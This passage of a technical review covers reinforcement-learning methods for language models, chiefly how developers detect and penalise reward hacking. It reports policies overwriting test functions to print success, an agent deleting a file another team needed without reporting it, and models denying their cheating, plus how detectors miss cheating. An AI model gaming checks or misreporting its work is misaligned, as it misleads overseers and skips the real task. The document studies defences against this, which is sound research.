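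SignCert-PO adds almost no compute time, because scoring an attempt already produces the features it needs. A training step with Pythia 1B took 7.5 seconds with or without it, compared with 9.9 seconds for BSPO and 10.9 for AdvPO. Dai and colleagues describe BSPO's overhead as negligible, but they compared it with PPO, which, unlike Dr. GRPO, already has a value model.

SignCert-PO also works alongside an earlier method, developed by three of the same researchers, that retrains the reward model on the policy's new responses during training. With Pythia 1B, retraining alone raised the result from 21.0% under plain training to 57.6%, and adding SignCert-PO raised it to 62.3%. The retraining results come from single runs, so the additional gain from SignCert-PO is uncertain.

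### Does the radius find the wrong signs?

Ono and colleagues tested the radius directly by sorting eight attempts at each of 500 summarisation prompts into ten bands by radius. The proxy's advantage signs matched the gold model's more often in the bands with larger radii. When they added random noise to all of the proxy's weights, attempts with larger radii also tended to keep the same advantage sign more often, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

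They also measured how often, during training, the proxy and the gold model disagreed about which of two responses from the current policy was better. In a group of two, such a disagreement is a sign error. With Pythia 1B, the average error rate was 47% under plain training, barely better than chance, and 37% under SignCert-PO with q = 0.4. SignCert-PO therefore kept the policy closer to responses that the proxy could rank correctly, but the proxy still misranked more than a third of the pairs.

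Most of the benefit seems to come from discounting small advantages. When Ono and colleagues grouped attempts by the multiplier each received, the size of the advantage varied strongly between groups, while the feature distance hardly varied. A simpler version that ignores distance, and so moves every advantage towards zero by the same amount, still reached 54.3%. The distance term added the remaining 5.7 points.

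### Where it helped less

The next table shows how the win rate on summaries with Pythia 1B depended on the number of preference pairs and on q. The first row averages three runs and the others are single runs.

| Preference pairs | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO, q = 0.1 | SignCert-PO, q = 0.4 | SignCert-PO, best of six settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116,000 | 21.0% | 20.3% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 580,000 | 63.3% | 51.0% | 66.4% | 68.0% |
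| 1.2 million | 55.3% | 66.8% | 77.9% | 77.9% |
| 2.3 million | 64.1% | 53.3% | 43.0% | 56.1% |

The gain was largest with the smallest dataset, which also costs a developer the least. At 2.3 million pairs, all six settings did worse than plain training. Ono and colleagues attribute this to overfitting in the reward model, which had seen 20 pairs for every prompt. But in the run at q = 0.4, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 69% of rankings, compared with 60% under plain training, yet the policy ended 21 points lower. Evidently, keeping the policy where the reward model ranks attempts well is not enough to produce a good policy.

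The Qwen2.5 1.5B results show that correcting a reward model that needs little correction can do harm. Even with 116,000 pairs, the proxy ranked 66% of attempts correctly during plain training. Raising q from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 66.0% to 53.6%, as one would expect from a rule that reverses a fixed share of updates however reliable they are. With more data, the win rate was about 95% with or without the method.

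Ono and colleagues also kept a KL penalty in their main summarisation runs, with a coefficient between 0.005 and 0.1, so those runs don't show how well SignCert-PO works without one.

A developer would also struggle to choose q. Ono and colleagues picked the settings for every method by the highest gold win rate on the evaluation prompts, but real training has no gold model. With 116,000 pairs, q = 0.4 was the best setting for Pythia 1B but would have left Qwen2.5 1.5B's win rate seven points below plain training, while q = 0.1, the best setting for Qwen, gave Pythia no improvement. The proxy's accuracy isn't a safe guide, because it tended to rise with q even where the win rate fell. Choosing settings with the gold model inflates the results of all the methods in the comparison, though perhaps SignCert-PO's most among the corrections, since it had six candidate settings against four for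 AdvPO and three for BSPO.

### Would a strong length bias pass as a robust sign?

Probably, although this is an inference from the formula and not something the experiments tested. The advantage is w · (hⱼ − h̄), so dividing it by the distance leaves

Δⱼ = ‖w‖ · |cos θⱼ|

where θⱼ is the angle between the reward model's weights and the attempt's difference from the group mean. The radius is therefore largest for attempts that stand out in exactly the ways the reward model cares about most. If it cares a lot about length, an attempt that stands out by its length will have a large radius.

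Suppose a reward model has two features, quality and length, and wrongly gives each a weight of 1. The table shows four invented attempts with ε = 0.3. Quality and length are measured as differences from the group mean, so the quality column is also the advantage each attempt should get.

| Attempt | Quality | Length | Reward model's advantage | Radius | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average but padded | 0 | +2 | +2.0 | 1.00 | +1.40 |
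| Good and short | +2 | −1.5 | +0.5 | 0.20 | −0.25 |
| Poor and slightly long | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.45 | −0.16 |
| Poor and short | −1 | −1 | −2.0 | 1.41 | −1.58 |

The padded attempt keeps 70% of an advantage that its quality doesn't justify. The correction also changes the sign of the best attempt's advantage from right to wrong, because the bias had nearly cancelled that attempt's lead in quality and made the sign look unreliable.

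Ono and colleagues suggest the opposite, that verbose or template-like responses are often outliers in feature space and so have small radii despite large advantages. They illustrate this with a toy problem of eight possible responses, two of which exploit the proxy. Plain training settles on those two, while SignCert-PO avoids them. But the proxy there gives the exploitable features a weight of only 0.4, compared with 1.0 for the genuine ones. With equal weights, the two kinds of response could have similar radii.

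The measurements on real attempts also count against the suggestion. The multipliers depended mainly on the size of the advantage, so a large error can keep most of its weight. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes a related problem in ordinary GRPO, where one spuriously extreme score distorts the group's mean and standard deviation and still receives a disproportionately large advantage.

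The summarisation runs could reveal little about length because they capped responses at 53 or 63 tokens. In one published example, when asked for seven iconic places in Colorado, the plainly trained policy added several sentences of padding, while the SignCert-PO policy gave only a list. In another, which summarised a post about a reluctant admirer, all five trained policies added appeals for advice or worries about the outcome that the human-written summary doesn't contain. The SignCert-PO summary was the most coherent of the five but still ended with "Help!" A fairer test would remove the token cap, use a reward model with a known length bias, and compare the radii of long and short attempts that the gold model scores equally.

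## Penalising attempts flagged as cheating on coding tasks

On coding tasks, the reward usually comes from running the policy's program against tests, so there is no reward model to debias. The policy can still earn a reward without doing the task, for example by replacing the tests with ones that always pass. The simplest remedy is to repair the environment so that the policy can't change the tests. Where developers have missed a loophole or can't close it, they can penalise the attempts that use it. This requires a detector to identify cheating, much as Dynalize required a judge to check each attempt for known faults.

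### How cheating came back in a test-rewriting experiment

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used GRPO to train two small policies, Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 3B, on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The policy could also overwrite the function that runs the tests, although no prompt told it to. Wu and Tang acknowledge that removing this permission would be simpler than any penalty, but they kept it because it makes cheating easy to recognise and count.

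Training went through three phases, and the pattern held across five random seeds for both policies:

1. **Failed cheating (roughly steps 0 to 10).** Many attempts replaced the tests from the very first step, but with new tests that the policy's own program couldn't pass.
2. **Honest work (steps 10 to 25).** The policy mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
3. **Successful cheating (from about step 25).** The policy went back to replacing the tests, this time with code that simply printed a success message. This soon dominated training.

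A developer who looked only at step 20 would have concluded that the policy had given up cheating.

Wu and Tang argue that the models returned to cheating because they earned too little reward from honest solutions. When the researchers switched to easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to cheating. Llama solved fewer of them and still returned to cheating. The researchers then limited how many correct attempts could contribute to each update, and cheating returned sooner when the limit was lower. This second experiment is the stronger evidence, because it reduced the reward from honest solutions without changing the problems.

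### A shortcut score from the policy's internal states

Wu and Tang's remedy, Advantage Modification, detects cheating from the policy's internal representations. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than coding. In one pair, the first speaker closes support tickets without fixing anything because the metric counts closures, and the second fixes the underlying problem. For 60 of the pairs, they took the model's representation at the end of each sentence and averaged the differences between the two sentences in each pair, much as HARVE does, to get a "shortcut" direction. An attempt's score measures how far its representation points in that direction.

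The score was higher for a random cheating attempt than for a random honest one 97% of the time. For directions representing verbosity, formality and code style, the figure was 51% to 57%, close to chance. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated followed the cheating rate less closely than the shortcut direction did. The sentence pairs contain no code, so a developer could build this detector without any examples of cheating on programming problems.

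The paper's definition of the score doesn't make sense as written. It takes the score from the last token of the prompt, which all the attempts in a group share, so they would all get the same score and none would ever be penalised. Elsewhere, the paper describes scores computed from each attempt's own states, which is the only reading that fits the results.

### Two penalties and a change of sign

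The method first standardises the scores within each group, so that z is an attempt's distance from the group's average score in standard deviations. It penalises only attempts with a positive z. There are two versions, where r is the reward, α sets the strength and σ is the same squeezing function as in the Bradley-Terry model:

Additive: new reward = r − α · z

Multiplicative: new reward = r · (1 − α · σ(z))

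If a successful cheating attempt has a reward of 3.5 and a z of 1.5, and α is 2, the additive penalty lowers the reward to 3.5 − 2 × 1.5 = 0.5. The multiplicative penalty lowers it to 3.5 × (1 − 2 × 0.82), or about −2.2, since σ(1.5) is about 0.82.

Both penalties act before GRPO compares the attempts, so Advantage Modification, despite its name, changes the advantages by changing the rewards. In the table, the other three attempts in a group of four are honest failures that compiled and have below-average shortcut scores. The advantages are shown before division by the standard deviation.

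| Penalty (α = 2) | Cheating attempt: reward | Cheating attempt: advantage | Each honest failure: reward | Each honest failure: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | +2.25 | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| Additive | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Multiplicative | −2.2 | −2.0 | 0.5 | +0.7 |

The additive penalty only cancels the incentive to cheat, while the multiplicative one reverses it.

At α = 2, the multiplicative penalty, which Wu and Tang call a discount, makes every positive reward with an above-average shortcut score negative. For any positive z, σ(z) is above 0.5, so α · σ(z) is above 1 and the factor in brackets is negative. At α = 1, the factor stays positive, and the cheating attempt in the example would keep 0.64 points, still more than an honest failure. Its reward would fall below 0.5 only if z were above 1.8.

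This change of sign may explain a result from the paper's test of different penalty strengths. With the multiplicative penalty, Phi-4-mini's cheating rate dropped from 84.0% at α = 1 to 24.9% at α = 2, then levelled off. If the sign matters most, the rate should level off, because a higher α makes the negative rewards larger but cannot reverse their sign again.

### What the penalties achieved

Wu and Tang compared Advantage Modification with two other uses of a detector. One removed the shortcut direction from the policy's internal states during generation. The other applied an ordinary penalty to attempts that Claude Haiku 4.5 judged to have exploited the evaluator. After training, they measured the cheating rate with the loophole open and accuracy on LeetCode problems with it closed. Each cell gives the cheating rate, then the accuracy.

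| Treatment | Phi-4-mini | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% / 1.2% | 78.9% / 1.9% | 79.0% / 11.5% | 75.2% / 14.0% |
| Direction removed during generation | 72.3% / 6.1% | 53.4% / 3.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Judge penalty | 31.6% / 8.1% | 23.6% / 4.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Additive penalty | 64.8% / 4.2% | 47.8% / 3.0% | 47.9% / 13.2% | 44.0% / 16.2% |
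| Multiplicative penalty | 24.9% / 12.0% | 15.1% / 5.1% | 18.1% / 20.1% | 16.0% / 24.5% |

The multiplicative penalty did best in every column. It also recovered most of the lost ability to solve problems, compared with the 15.2% that Phi-4-mini and the 6.8% that Llama reached when trained without the loophole. The Llama and Qwen3 results are a fairer test than the Phi-4-mini results, which Wu and Tang used to choose α = 2.

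After training, between 15% and 25% of attempts still involved cheating. The score is relative to the group, so if all 16 attempts in a group involve cheating, those with below-average scores keep their full reward. The judge penalty came within nine points on both models tested. The comparison between the two versions of Advantage Modification is also less informative than it looks, because α = 2 has a different effect in each. The additive penalty puts a successful cheating attempt below an honest failure only when z is above 1.5, while the multiplicative penalty does so for any positive z. Raising α to 5 for the additive penalty did not solve this, because accuracy fell.

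Wu and Tang also tested whether the penalties reduce accuracy when models train in an environment where cheating is impossible. Phi-4-mini's LeetCode accuracy was 15.2% without a penalty, 15.0% with the multiplicative penalty and 12.7% with the additive one. Llama's was 6.8% with or without the multiplicative penalty and 6.4% with the additive one. Wu and Tang attribute these differences to sampling variation.

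It is surprising that the multiplicative penalty does little harm, because it makes the reward negative for every correct, honest attempt whose shortcut score is even slightly above average. It probably does little harm because correct attempts still get a higher reward on average. If shortcut scores are normally distributed and independent of correctness, the average reward is about 1.1 for a correct attempt and about 0.2 for a failed one that compiles. The penalty makes the training signal noisier, but the signal still favours solving the problem.

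### Penalising or discarding

A developer can also discard flagged attempts before the update, which leaves their probability unchanged instead of lowering it as a penalty would. Discarding should do less harm when the detector wrongly flags an honest attempt, but it should also do less to discourage cheating.

Wong, Engels and Nanda developed a benchmark for comparing such remedies in *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026). In its first version, from December 2025, they trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems with a similar test-overwriting loophole. The model almost never used the loophole before training, but after 200 steps of GRPO without a remedy, it cheated on about 79% of problems.

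With a perfect detector, both remedies nearly eliminated cheating. The cheating rate stayed at about 0% when flagged attempts were penalised and rose to 0.9% when they were discarded. The rate rose with discarding, even though the detector missed nothing, because some attempts solved the problem and also overwrote the tests. These did not count as cheating, so they stayed in training, and the habit of overwriting tests kept growing. A penalty discourages whatever the flagged attempts have in common, including habits that also occur in unflagged attempts.

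The researchers then tried imperfect detectors. Across all of these detectors, cheating ended above 20% in four runs that discarded flagged attempts and in one run that penalised them. With detectors of equal quality, accuracy was 2.3 percentage points higher with discarding (95% interval 0.3 to 4.3). This fits the expected tradeoff, because GRPO applies a penalty to the whole attempt, so a false alarm teaches the policy to avoid everything in a good solution.

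A detector's accuracy was a poor predictor of how well the penalty worked. With a simulated detector that was 90% accurate, cheating averaged 15% across three runs because it became widespread in one of them. A simple classifier that read the policy's internal states was only 80% accurate during training, yet cheating stayed at 0% in all three runs. Because outcomes varied this much, one successful run is weak evidence that a remedy works.

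The 2026 version added a medical-chat environment that partly rewards sycophancy. The best remedies produced policies about as good as those trained without a loophole, with no significant increase in cheating. A second follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), added a biography-writing task in which the policy can earn reward by inventing facts. With better detectors, cheating in the chat and biography tasks fell from 70–100% to 0%. Including easier problems in the coding task could also reduce cheating, as Wu and Tang had found with Phi-4-mini.

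### How large the penalty has to be

Two further studies show how the effect of a penalty's size depends on how much reward the policy can earn honestly. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a number game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The policy can edit both the file for its solution and the file that checks it. The true answer is easy to verify, so the researchers can measure cheating exactly.

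Only two of eight models learned to cheat when they went straight into reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 example solutions written by a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to cheat. After this, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's cheating rate above 96%.

The study tested penalties on the model most susceptible to cheating. A correct solution earned 1 point, a failed one earned 0, and a successful cheat earned 1 − p, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Even under the largest penalty, a successful cheat earned 0.25, more than an honest failure, but all three penalties brought cheating below 20%. Larger penalties reduced it more. The model's ability to solve the game recovered and kept improving. A strict instruction not to modify the tests also reduced cheating, but it drove the true success rate to zero.

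Such lenient penalties can work because GRPO compares each attempt with the others in its group. A cheating attempt gets a negative advantage whenever the group's average reward is above 1 − p. With p = 0.75, the average has to exceed only 0.25, which is easy if the policy often solves the game honestly, but with p = 0.25 it has to exceed 0.75. On problems that the policy almost always fails, neither penalty would discourage cheating.

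The penalty also reduced cheating on other tasks. As it increased, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems. But removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning worked best. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the policy solved about 78% of the games, more than under any penalty. Filtering requires checking every example once, while the penalty requires a detector throughout training, although here comparing the files before and after each attempt was enough.

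Honest success was much rarer in the experiments by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*. They trained Qwen3-8B on competitive programming problems with tests that it could read but not edit. The policy could cheat by writing a program that printed the expected outputs, and the prompt explicitly allowed this. Their detector, also called HACKTRACE, reads the internal states that the policy computes anyway while writing code, and produces a score ψ between 0 and 1. The reward is

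Reward = (1 if the visible tests pass, otherwise 0) − λ · ψ

If the detector flags a successful cheating attempt with full confidence, the attempt receives a reward of 1 − λ, while an honest attempt that fails receives about 0. The table shows the results on new problems after training on a set in which some of the visible tests were wrong, so only cheating solutions could pass them. Each row is an average over 16 runs.

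| λ | Reward for detected, successful cheating | Passing solutions that cheated | Attempts that passed honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | −9 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

At λ = 0.5, the penalty had almost no effect, because cheating still earned a higher reward than failing and the policy rarely passed the tests honestly. Khalifa and colleagues' penalty of 0.5 left the same reward for cheating, yet it worked in a game that the policy could learn to solve. Jiang and colleagues found that λ = 1 was enough with more training. In six runs that continued to step 360, cheating had disappeared over the last 100 steps, and 21.3% of attempts passed honestly.

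The large penalty also worked on a bigger policy, Qwen3-14B, where λ = 10 reduced cheating among passing solutions from 95.9% to 4.0%. These figures don't measure how often models cheat unprompted. Under a neutral prompt, fewer than 1% of attempts involved cheating.

Jiang and colleagues also labelled 173,561 attempts at coding tasks, recording separately whether each one tried to cheat and whether the cheating worked. Detectors trained only on successful cheating were poor at recognising attempts to cheat in general, because their training labels counted failed cheating as honest work. When the policy could edit the tests, one of these detectors rated a cheating attempt as more likely to be cheating than an honest one only 13% of the time, far worse than guessing. Detectors trained to recognise any attempt to cheat got at least 94% of the same comparisons right. This matters for a penalty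 because a policy may fail at cheating before it succeeds, as Wu and Tang's first phase showed.

A detector that works well in one environment may work poorly in another. The version of HACKTRACE that worked best as a penalty ranked 98.7% of pairs correctly in its own environment, but only 63.4% on a different set of programming problems. Another version was slightly less accurate in the original environment but ranked 91.7% of pairs correctly on the different set.

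### GRAFT: confining what flagged attempts teach

A penalty can lose its force when its detector is weak. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, propose a way to use a detector without changing the reward at all. Their method, GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning), uses the detector to choose which of the policy's parameters an attempt may change:

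1. The researchers freeze the original model and add two small sets of new parameters, one to keep and one to remove.
2. The policy makes its attempts with both sets switched on.
3. An unflagged attempt updates both sets. A flagged attempt updates only the removable set, at double strength.
4. In parallel, the policy trains on a separate task that offers no way to cheat, with only the permanent set switched on.
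5. After training, the researchers delete the removable set, along with whatever the policy learned there.

GRAFT also leaves flagged attempts out of the group mean. In the earlier example with attempts A to D, setting D's advantage to zero left the good attempt B with an advantage of −0.5. If a detector flagged D, GRAFT would compare the other three, which scored 2, 4 and 5, with their own mean of 3.67. B's advantage would then be +0.33 before division by the standard deviation, so training would make B more likely.

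Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Countdown-Code with Qwen3-8B, using a detector that they deliberately gave blind spots. When flagged attempts were penalised, the trained policy still cheated on about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, the policy cheated on up to 38% of attempts while both sets of parameters were active, but almost never after the researchers deleted the removable set. The final policy solved about 16 percentage points more games than the starting model, on par with the best alternatives. Deleting parameters was not enough by itself, because the policy still cheated on about 22% of attempts after the deletion when every attempt had updated both sets.

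It is not clear why this also prevents cheating that the detector never flags. The removable parameters may already contain features related to cheating, so an update from an unflagged attempt would mostly strengthen those features rather than change the permanent parameters. Ward and colleagues describe their evidence for this explanation as weak.

They also adapted GRAFT to supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from fixed examples. Half of the examples used to train Qwen3-32B contained cheating, and the detector identified a fifth of those. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the model trained with GRAFT never did, while a model trained only on honest examples cheated on about 30% of them. Without that prompt, models trained with most methods, including GRAFT, cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, so GRAFT had no clear advantage. Each result comes from a single training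 run.

GRAFT also has drawbacks. The policy may learn something useful in the removable parameters and lose it when those parameters are removed. If nearly all attempts during training involve cheating, the policy also has few honest ones to learn from. In six small test environments, GRAFT suppressed cheating better than a penalty did, but it often produced a policy that was worse at the task. Ward and colleagues chose environments in which penalties were known to fail, so their results don't show how often penalties fail in practice. Ward and colleagues suggest that developers with several detectors could use some for penalties and others for GRAFT.

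### How often current models cheat

Frontier models still cheat, at very different rates. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (TechRadar), reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The results come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking test measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

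*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test that repeats each variant five times. A model counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, a model had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

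The table combines Gray Swan's scores with figures from a Ukrainian news report on the same test, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
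| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. With so few repeats, small differences among them may be due to chance, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for that.

A low rate on one test doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on five slightly older OpenAI and Anthropic models in cybersecurity tests. All five tried to cheat, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) adds that most of them would not admit it when asked. The tasks and models differ from Gray Swan's, so we can't tell from the two sets of figures whether cheating has declined.

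Gray Swan's scores measure how finished models behave, so they don't show why some cheat so much less than others. Penalties, discarded attempts, cleaner fine-tuning data and repaired test environments could all have contributed. The AI Security Institute believes that the tendency to cheat depends largely on training techniques, including alignment training, and not only on a model's capability. That would fit the gap between Google DeepMind's two models, but it doesn't identify which technique caused it.

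## A length penalty that pushed down correct answers

A penalty can also lower the probability of correct answers. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens more than a problem needs, so developers give shorter correct answers a higher reward. When GRPO compares rewards within a group, the reward for a long correct answer can fall below the mean, which gives that answer a negative advantage.

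*Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026), the technical report on the two Metis-1.6 language models, describes a training run with this fault and derives the point at which it appears. Vollmer built both models alone. The run used the larger one, Logos, which has 10 billion parameters.

### When a correct answer falls below the mean

Each attempt at a mathematics or science problem earned one of three rewards:

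- 1 if it was correct and no longer than the median correct attempt in its group
- 0.5 if it was correct but longer
- 0 if it was wrong

Suppose a fraction p of the attempts in a group are correct. Half of the correct attempts earn 1 and the other half, which are long, earn 0.5, so the group's mean reward is 0.75p. A long correct attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.75p, which is negative when p is above two thirds. In a group of 16, that means 11 or more correct attempts.

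| Correct attempts out of 16 | Mean reward | Advantage, short and correct | Advantage, long and correct | Advantage, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.375 | +0.625 | +0.125 | −0.375 |
| 12 | 0.5625 | +0.4375 | −0.0625 | −0.5625 |
| 16 | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.25 | (none) |

Vollmer then divided these values by a scale shared across the whole batch, which changes their size but not their sign.

A long correct attempt always earns 0.5 more than a wrong one. But the mean reward rises as the policy improves, and the update pushes down any long correct attempt whose reward is below the mean. With 12 of 16 attempts correct, this push is only a ninth as strong as the push against a wrong attempt. When all 16 are correct, the update depends on length alone.

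A smaller penalty raises the threshold. If long correct attempts lose λ and a share q of the correct attempts count as short, the long ones get a negative advantage when

p > (1 − λ) / (1 − λ(1 − q))

If half the correct attempts count as short, the threshold is 86% for λ = 0.25 and 95% for λ = 0.1. It is below 100% for any positive λ, so when every attempt in a group is correct, the longer answers always get a negative advantage.

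A larger length penalty can give a correct answer a negative advantage even when a smaller share of the group is correct. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had described the same reversal a year earlier with an example of six attempts, three of them correct. A length penalty cut the three correct rewards from 1 to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, and the advantage of the longest correct attempt fell from 1 to −0.17.

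### How the reasoning run went

The run started from a Logos checkpoint that had lost accuracy on hard questions after an earlier stage of reinforcement learning made its answers much shorter. Vollmer blames the prompts in that stage, three quarters of which were formatting and tool-calling tasks that need little reasoning. The table shows accuracy on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and on the February 2026 HMMT, a mathematics competition.

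| Checkpoint | GPQA Diamond | Median tokens on GPQA Diamond | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reinforcement learning | 52.02% | 13,857 | 39.39% |
| Start of the reasoning run | 35.86% | 978 | 12.12% |
| Step 40 | 43.94% | 1,122 | 36.36% |
| Step 50 | 41.41% | 1,002 | 42.42% |
| Step 78 | 34.34% | 676 | 24.24% |

By step 50 the policy scored slightly higher on HMMT than the original model while using less than a fifth of the tokens. By step 78 it had lost all of its gain on GPQA Diamond and more than half of its gain on HMMT.

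Vollmer's explanation is that the policy improved on the training problems until the easier groups passed the two-thirds threshold. By step 78, the average success rate had risen above 56.7% and the length budget had shrunk to 1,240 tokens. Training then made correct derivations of 1,200 to 3,000 tokens less likely. Vollmer argues that short answers alone were not the problem, because the policy did well at step 40 with answers of about 1,100 tokens.

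The derivation is right, but the causal claim is less secure. Answers may have become too short by step 78, when the median was 40% shorter than at step 40, and the good result at step 40 doesn't rule this out. The reward would have encouraged shortening even without negative advantages, because short correct attempts always gained more than long ones. GPQA Diamond accuracy had also started to fall by step 50, while HMMT accuracy was still rising. The evidence comes from one run with small tests, and the HMMT scores correspond to 4, 12, 14 and 8 correct answers out of 33.

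*Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics, with and without a plain length penalty on correct answers. The penalised model scored 9 points lower on GSM8K, which contains school-level problems, but less than 2 points lower on each of three harder benchmarks. Easy problems should suffer most if the damage comes from groups where nearly every attempt is correct. The two runs used slightly different algorithms, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the penalty.

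### What clamping changes

Vollmer's fix takes one line of code. If a correct attempt has a negative advantage, set it to zero:

New advantage = max(0, A) for every correct attempt

In the group with 12 correct attempts, the long ones now get 0 instead of −0.0625, and nothing else changes. The case for a clamp is stronger here than in SignCert-PO because a program had already confirmed that the answers were right, whereas the reversed advantages in SignCert-PO reflected doubt about a reward model's judgement.

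Subtracting the mean makes a group's advantages add up to zero, but the clamp raises the sum to +0.375 with 12 correct attempts and +2 with 16. When every attempt in a group is correct, training no longer directly pushes any of them down.

The clamp weakens the pressure on long correct answers, but they still become less likely because probabilities have to add up to one. In a simple model of training, a response's probability grows at a rate equal to its advantage minus the average advantage. The probability of a long correct answer in the group of 12 then falls at a rate of about 0.02, compared with 0.06 without the clamp. In the all-correct group, it falls at a rate of 0.125, compared with 0.25.

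Nobody knows whether the clamp would have prevented the reasoning run's decline, because Vollmer devised it after that run had finished and never repeated the run. Three other runs, for coding, knowledge and agent tasks, used the clamp, but they lasted only 2, 18 and 20 steps respectively and ended well before the point where the reasoning run declined. The knowledge run raised HMMT accuracy from 12.12% to 33.33%, but the reasoning run reached 36.36% by step 40 without a clamp.

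### Clipping, rescaling and comparing like with like

In *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025) had already used clipping to correct the signs of advantages, for both correct and wrong answers. Their reward is −1 for an attempt that exceeds the maximum length, so a wrong answer can get a positive advantage. If three of four attempts run over the limit and the other finishes with a wrong answer, the mean reward is −0.75 and the wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.75. Their rule caps the advantage of wrong answers at zero. It raises any negative advantage of a correct answer to the smallest positive advantage in the group, whereas Vollmer's rule raises it only to zero. In Vollmer's group of 12, their rule would give every correct answer the same advantage, +0.4375, which would remove the incentive to be brief.

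Tan and colleagues' full method also reduces the advantage of tokens written after the policy first reaches the right answer. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 71.1% on four mathematics benchmarks using 4,656 tokens per answer, compared with 71.3% and 7,263 tokens for ordinary GRPO. When they kept the length penalty and the clipping but dropped the token-level reduction, accuracy fell to 68.9%, just below the starting model's 69.3%, so getting the signs of the advantages right was evidently not enough to protect accuracy.

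In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) took almost the opposite view, blaming the usual loss of accuracy on the training algorithm rather than the length penalty. They used a blunt penalty that cuts off every attempt at 4,000 tokens and gives unfinished ones zero. The first problem they identified was that GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation. If one of 16 attempts finishes in time with the right answer, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.9, compared with 1.0 for each success in an evenly split group, even though a lone success under a tight limit is partly luck. Batch-wise normalisation still subtracts the group mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which reduces the ratio between those two advantages from 3.9 to 1.9.

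On the AIME 2024 problems, accuracy kept falling under GRPO, but with batch-wise normalisation it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended up about 3% better at a similar length. Switching to batch-wise normalisation could not have helped Vollmer, who already used a batch-level scale.

Batch-wise normalisation didn't restore all the lost accuracy either. Liu and colleagues also let each update raise the probability of unlikely tokens by more, and they discarded groups in which every attempt earned the same reward. This removed nearly half of all prompts early in training, because no attempt at them succeeded within the length limit, and almost 40% later, because every attempt did. With all these changes, a 7-billion-parameter model matched or beat its starting accuracy on five benchmarks with answers 69% shorter on average. Replacing the length penalty with more elaborate ones only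 changed the balance between accuracy and length.

DLER's results are some evidence against the view that negative advantages on long answers cause the harm. Its cut-off treats an attempt that would have reached the right answer at 5,000 tokens exactly like a wrong one, yet accuracy held up, though not in every case. With a stronger 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.4% to 63.5%, and Liu and colleagues recovered it only by merging part of the trained model's changes back into the original.

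Another method, DRPO, compares correct answers only with each other. Every correct answer gets a positive weight, which is smaller if the answer is long, and wrong answers can't affect how the length reward is distributed. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with DRPO wrote 77% less on GSM8K and lost 1.1% in performance, while the closest rival wrote 68% less and lost 4.3%.

Peng and colleagues instead calculate a separate length advantage among the correct answers and multiply it by the group's success rate. Their model scored 85.0% on GSM8K with 1,211 tokens per answer, compared with 85.1% and 1,921 tokens when trained without a penalty. When every answer in a group is correct, their rule applies the length penalty at full strength and gives the longer answers a negative advantage. This is deliberate, because they think easy problems are the best place for a model to be brief. Whether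 a negative advantage for a correct answer is a mistake therefore depends on how large it is and whether the answer was longer than it needed to be.

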